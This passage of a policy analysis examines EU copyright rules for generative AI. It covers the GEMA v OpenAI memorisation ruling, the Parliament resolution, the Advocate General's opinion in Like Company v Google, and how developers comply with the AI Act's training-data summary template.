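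COMMUNIA had itself read the article broadly when it criticised the limit to web crawling. Its strongest remaining argument is that a provider decides how it acquires its training data but doesn't control every product that other companies build on its model. This is a good reason not to make providers police their customers, but it does not show that a provider's policy need not cover its own model's tendency to reproduce works.

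The AI Office had treated outputs as a possible part of the policy from the start. Its September 2024 questionnaire, which COMMUNIA answered, listed measures against infringing output among the options. The final Code takes the broader view that the policy should cover outputs, and Measure 1.4 applies whether a signatory uses the model in its own product or supplies it to others. However, only the courts can settle what the AI Act means.

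### Lyrics inside a model

A German court soon weakened the division between inputs and outputs. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers, in its case against OpenAI. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that this was itself a reproduction under copyright law. It found that the TDM exception did not apply, because retaining the lyrics goes beyond analysing them. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the outputs. The judgment was open to appeal.

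If higher courts agree, the assumption in COMMUNIA's 2023 paper that a trained model stores no copies is wrong for at least some works. Memorising a work would then infringe copyright even if no user ever prompted the model, and a provider's copyright policy could hardly leave this out. The case also fits poorly with COMMUNIA's description of users deliberately extracting similar output with specific instructions, because simple prompts were enough.

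The ruling does not undermine COMMUNIA's argument about parody, because the chatbot had not reproduced the lyrics for that purpose. It gives more weight to the third draft's approach, which COMMUNIA had supported. The court attached legal consequences to memorisation four months after the chairs published a Code that does not use the word.

### The exceptions in Parliament

COMMUNIA meanwhile had to defend the TDM exceptions themselves. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had drafted an own-initiative report on copyright and generative AI, which can urge the Commission to propose laws but cannot oblige it to. His original draft claimed that training generative models falls outside the existing copyright framework. COMMUNIA replied in *INI on copyright and generative AI* that this claim contradicted the AI Act and created uncertainty for people trying to comply with the law, such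 as researchers and developers of public-interest AI. It recommended that the Legal Affairs Committee reject the report in January 2026, even after amendments had softened it.

The committee approved the amended report, and Parliament adopted it in March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* presents the resolution as recognising that the exceptions apply to AI training. But the European Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, describes the directive's application to generative training as "ambiguous" and calls for clarification.

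The resolution's wording on outputs is close to what COMMUNIA had wanted in the Code. It asks the Commission to explore measures against infringing output that do not prevent the generation of lawful content, including parody, quotation and private use. The resolution has no legal force, but it addresses the risk of blocking lawful parody more directly than Measure 1.4 does.

COMMUNIA's main remaining objection was to the resolution's request that the Commission consider giving news publishers and broadcasters "full control" over the use of their content by AI, subject to their "explicit consent". COMMUNIA feared that this would take news out of the TDM exceptions and create a new exclusive right for one group of rightsholders. Parliament's summary suggests a milder arrangement, in which publishers have a working way to exclude such uses.

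### Like Company v Google

The EU's Court of Justice is now considering these questions in its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, sued Google in Budapest over the use of its articles in Gemini's training and answers. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice to interpret EU law, and the Grand Chamber heard the case on 10 March 2026, according to Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller (2026).

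In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the judges to decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. He still gave his view that the TDM exception generally allows the use of protected works to train large language models. This supports the premise COMMUNIA had defended since 2023, though Szpunar (2026) cautions in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

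The rest of the opinion concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot fetches web pages while it prepares an answer. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Szpunar considers two factors in deciding whether this infringes a publisher's reproduction right:

1. Whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, in particular by getting round an effective technical barrier such as a paywall.
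2. Whether the answer only reports facts, or reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

His example of unlawful access matches the Code's ban on circumvention and comes close to COMMUNIA's reading, although the words "in particular" allow for other kinds of unlawful access. His treatment of answers also supports COMMUNIA's claim that resemblance alone is not enough, because publishers have no monopoly on the news itself.

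Szpunar's view on liability was less favourable to COMMUNIA. He considers a chatbot's provider liable for infringing uses if they are inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken adequate measures to counter them credibly and effectively. If the judges agree, companies will have a strong reason to filter answers whatever the Code requires. Measure 1.4 would not cover the articles in this case, because its technical safeguards concern only training content and the chatbot fetched the articles live. Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, which has not yet ruled.

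## How much developers must disclose about training data

Authors cannot easily check whether developers obey their opt-outs. Developers keep their training data on private servers, and listeners can seldom tell from a generated song which recordings the model was trained on. If a developer ignored a musician's opt-out, the musician would have little evidence to take to court. COMMUNIA therefore called copyright transparency "essential to uphold the EU copyright framework for AI training".

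Disclosure was compatible with COMMUNIA's defence of users, because a developer that names its sources can still copy everything the copyright exceptions allow, and people who prompt a model lose no freedom.

### Sources, not individual works

In October 2023, while the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, COMMUNIA published a joint position with Creative Commons, which provides widely used free copyright licences. The *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023) rejects requiring developers to list every work, calling this impractical and unnecessary for implementing opt-outs. It supports transparency about all training data, not only protected works, with lighter duties for small, non-commercial and open-source developers.

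The claim that opt-outs don't need item-by-item lists is debatable. The musician might learn from a list of sources that a developer collected data from the video platform where she publishes, but not whether the developer took her songs. To find that out, she would need a list of works or a tool for searching the data. A list of sources helps her more when it includes a public dataset, because she can download the dataset and check for her songs.

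In its September 2024 response, COMMUNIA asked for a list of the primary datasets and a description of all other sources, covering every stage of training. For scraped data, it wanted a weighted list of the top domains, presumably showing how much each website contributed. For licensed data, it wanted to know whether the licence was exclusive. Providers that also run an AI system would have to explain how they protect users' freedom of expression, for example when a filter might block a lawful quotation or parody.

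In a post accompanying its comments, COMMUNIA said developers should disclose when they collected data from each source and the cut-off date for opting out. With both dates, a musician could tell whether she had opted out in time for a particular model.

COMMUNIA said the summary should also serve privacy, research and freedom of expression. Someone might want to know whether a developer trained on a forum where they had discussed an illness, and a researcher might want to know which languages were rare in the training data. COMMUNIA did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold any of this information.

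### The AI Office's outline

The European AI Office (2025) presented its outline of the template on 17 January 2025. It promised to reveal "the ingredients but not the secret recipe" of a model's training data. Developers would describe every type of source, but would have to name only the largest datasets and websites:

- **Datasets:** those that made up more than 5 percent of the data in their category. This applied to public datasets and to private ones from third parties, but not to data licensed from rightsholders.
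- **Websites:** the top 10 percent of scraped domain names for each modality, meaning each type of data, such as text or images.
- **Websites scraped by small and medium-sized companies:** the top 5 percent or 1,000 domain names, whichever was lower, unless the model posed systemic risks.

The outline was an attempt to balance conflicting answers to the 2024 consultation. AI companies had argued that detailed disclosure could create security vulnerabilities or weaken their competitive position. They opposed naming individual works or web addresses, and wanted a broad interpretation of trade secrets. In its slides, the AI Office attributed a demand for work-by-work disclosure to both rightsholders and non-governmental organisations, although COMMUNIA, itself a non-governmental organisation, had rejected lists of individual works in 2023.

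The outline did not bring the two sides closer. According to COMMUNIA, AI companies opposed naming any domains and wanted to decide for themselves which datasets counted as large. Rightsholders and civil society organisations wanted complete lists of domains and datasets. COMMUNIA's own request, made in September 2024, covered only primary datasets and top domains.

### How to avoid a threshold

In Open Future's *Our feedback on the first outline for the AI training data template* (2025), Zuzanna Warso and Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation warned that developers could avoid the 5 percent threshold by splitting a dataset such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages.

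Suppose a developer uses 100 terabytes of public datasets, 40 of them from Common Crawl. The developer must name Common Crawl because it makes up 40 percent of the category. But if the developer first divides it by language into ten datasets of 4 terabytes, each makes up only 4 percent, and the developer need not name any of them. With a threshold of 3 percent, the developer would have to name these ten, but not twenty datasets of 2 terabytes. Outsiders could not detect this trick without a complete list of datasets. Open Future therefore wanted a complete list, or at least a much lower threshold.

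COMMUNIA also objected that a single threshold would hide text, because text takes up less space than video. If a developer used 98 terabytes of video and 2 terabytes of text, the text would fall below 5 percent even if it was all the text in the category.

### What the final template requires

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025) solves both problems for public datasets. Developers must name any public dataset that exceeds 3 percent of the public data in at least one modality. They must measure its size after filtering and "without splitting the dataset". In the example, Common Crawl counts as one dataset even if the developer splits it, and the 2 terabytes of text count as 100 percent of the text.

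For other sources, the Commission requires less detail than the outline had proposed. Developers have to name private datasets from third parties only if those datasets are publicly known, and can describe others in general terms. For data licensed from rightsholders, they only have to confirm that they have licences and state the modalities. Instead of giving a size for each type of source, as the outline had proposed, they choose one of three size ranges for each modality across all sources. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so one model in that range could have been trained on thousands of times as much text as another.

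The Commission justifies the limited disclosure of licensed data by saying that the rightsholders are parties to the agreements. This reason does not cover people who are not parties, who may include a musician whose record company signed on her behalf.

### The list of websites

Developers must still list the top 10 percent of the domain names they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken from each. Small and medium-sized companies must list only the top 5 percent or 1,000 names, whichever is lower. If a large company scraped 2 million domains, it would have to list 200,000 of them, while a smaller company that scraped the same number would list 1,000.

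Ranking the listed domains by size favours large platforms. A musician will probably find a large video platform on the list, but not her own small site. She can write a robots.txt file only on her own site, and she would need to know whether crawlers had obeyed it. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a domain that is not on the list, but developers may refuse.

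The list also does not cover websites in datasets that others compiled. A developer that relies on Common Crawl has to name the archive, but not the sites in it.

The wording is also open to dispute. The outline required a separate list for each modality, whereas the final text refers to a single top 10 percent "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". In Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Warso objected that text sites could displace sites for other modalities. Suppose a developer scrapes text from 900 domains and music from 100 others. Separate lists would name 90 text sites and 10 music sites, but a single list of 100 could consist entirely of text sites if those ranked highest. The word "representative" counts against such a list, but it doesn't specify how many music sites the developer must include or how to compare the size of a song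 with the size of an article.

### The template against COMMUNIA's requests

The template meets COMMUNIA's requests best where they concern web crawling and worst where they concern licences and users.

| COMMUNIA's request in September 2024 | Final template | Result |
|---|---|---|
| List of primary datasets | Public datasets above 3 percent in any modality; main private datasets from third parties if publicly known | Partly met |
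| Description of other sources at all stages of training | General description of most types of source, from pre-training to fine-tuning | Largely met |
| Weighted list of top domains | Top 10 percent by size, with lower limits for smaller companies; no weights | Partly met |
| Crawling methodology | Names, purposes and behaviour of crawlers | Met |
| Time of collection for each source | Collection period for crawled data; latest date for the training data as a whole; little for other sources | Partly met |
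| Opt-out cut-off dates | Not required | Not met |
| Licensor and exclusivity of licences | Only whether licences exist, and for which modalities | Not met |
| Measures to respect opt-outs | Description of measures and of the protocols honoured | Met |
| Safeguards for users of AI systems | Not required | Not met |
| No withholding on grounds of trade secrets | Less detail for some sources, to protect trade secrets | Not met |

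The Commission agreed with COMMUNIA about whom the summary should serve. Its explanatory notice mentions privacy, scientific research and the freedom to receive information alongside copyright, and adds consumer protection, non-discrimination and competition.

The companies' trade-secret argument is strongest for the proportions in which they mix their data, since competitors could imitate a successful mix. The template does not require developers to disclose these proportions, but COMMUNIA's weighted list would have revealed some of them. The argument is weaker for website names. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that developers all rely on essentially the same public data for the main early stage of training. If so, competitors would learn little from a list of domains.

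*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) argues that copyright lawsuits have also given developers an incentive to conceal what data they used. xAI has challenged a similar disclosure law in California, arguing in part that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

### Public disclosure under the Code

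The public disclosures that COMMUNIA hoped to see in the Code concerned how developers handle opt-outs. The second draft committed signatories to publishing a summary of their copyright policy. COMMUNIA wanted this summary to contain at least three lists:

1. The piracy websites that the signatory excludes from crawling.
2. All the crawlers it uses.
3. The opt-out signals it honours besides robots.txt, and since when.

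The musician could use the second list to find the crawler names she needs for her robots.txt file. She could use the third to learn which other signals were worth using, and whether a developer already honoured them when it collected her songs.

The third draft now only encouraged signatories to publish a summary of their policy, and no longer required them to publish their opt-out measures. Instead, they would take "reasonable measures to enable affected rightsholders to obtain information" about their opt-out measures and crawlers, for example by publishing it. COMMUNIA took the changes as a sign that AI companies opposed such disclosures.

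The final Code kept this approach. COMMUNIA called it a "missed opportunity" and said it results in bilateral obligations between providers and rightsholders. A musician may have to approach each company separately, and researchers or associations that hold no rights in the works cannot rely on the commitment.

COMMUNIA published this verdict shortly before the template came out, and the template restored part of what the Code had lost. All providers, including those that did not sign the Code, must now name the crawlers that collected a model's training data and describe the opt-out protocols they honour. This covers much of COMMUNIA's second and third lists. But providers don't have to say when they began to honour a protocol, and they can wait to publish the summary until they release the model, after the crawling is over. They must also describe in general terms how they avoid or remove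 illegal content, but they don't have to list the piracy sites they exclude.

### The first summaries

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) assessed what developers had published by January 2026, five months after the duty took effect for new models. Gahntz had co-written Open Future's comments on the outline, so the study comes from people who wanted more disclosure.

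The researchers divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether the developer gave its name and whether it gave its contact details. Each check earned 1 point if the answer was sufficient, half a point if partly sufficient and none if insufficient. Important questions counted for more. The researchers used these results to calculate a transparency score (whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct) and a usefulness score (whether readers could easily obtain and understand it). One researcher scored each document and a second verified the result.

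They found only five documents to score, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

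Microsoft had not labelled its file as the summary required by the AI Act, but the researchers scored it because it had a similar structure. Microsoft had answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information.

The other four scores suggest that even small organisations can complete the form well. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* concludes that well-funded companies should be able to do the same. But the scores measure how well a developer completed the form, not how much the form reveals. Developers have to disclose very little about licensed data, so Bria, which trained its model only on such data, could score highly without naming any licensors.

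### More summaries, but no websites

Large developers began to publish summaries as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's powers took effect, AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, reported 39 summaries and 20 models without one. The typical grade in its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) was C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness, on a scale from A+ to F.

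None of the developers had named the specific websites they crawled. During the consultation, AI companies had opposed this requirement more firmly than any other part of the template, but it was kept. Most developers said they had used Common Crawl but did not say which version. Each version contains pages from a different period, so the musician could not check whether her site was in the one they used. She also could not block Mistral's crawlers by name, because Mistral had not identified them.

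Some answers were too vague to be useful. Microsoft wrote that it "may" use a certain method to filter illegal content, which does not show whether it used it for the model in question. Google covered whole families of models with one document, even where the models differed significantly. The researchers also had trouble finding the summaries. OpenAI, for example, put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

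AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* (2026), a newer count, lists 80 summaries and grades 64 of them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro received C+ and C. The best summary from the French developer Pleias received A+ on both. Meta, xAI and DeepSeek did not sign the voluntary Code's copyright chapter, but they have published summaries under the mandatory template.

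The group lists another 46 models that appear to need a summary but have none. This figure is preliminary because the template allows related models to share a summary in some cases. For instance, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may not need a second one if Sol is based on Luna and does not differ significantly from it.

The AI Office can order a developer to correct an inadequate summary, but it will not check whether the developer used a particular work, so the musician would still have to prove that her work was used. Orr doubts that more detailed lists would make developers accountable, because they would show what developers used but not why they chose it or how their crawlers decide which pages to collect. That is a serious limitation for researchers who study bias, but an author checking an opt-out mainly needs to know which sites a developer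 copied and when. The August summaries did not name the sites.

### Models released before August 2025

The summaries for these older models are due by August 2027. Developers may leave out information that they cannot recover despite their best efforts, or that would be a disproportionate burden to recover, but they must say so and explain why.

Open Future criticised this delay in July 2025 because it covered the models that then dominated the market, including GPT-4. It also feared that companies would present new models as updates to existing ones to postpone disclosure further. The evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic has published separate summaries for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the AI Accountability Lab found none for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which it considers already subject to the duty.

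A summary published in 2027 would come too late for an author to keep her work out of the older models' original training, but it could help her decide whether to sue over past copying.
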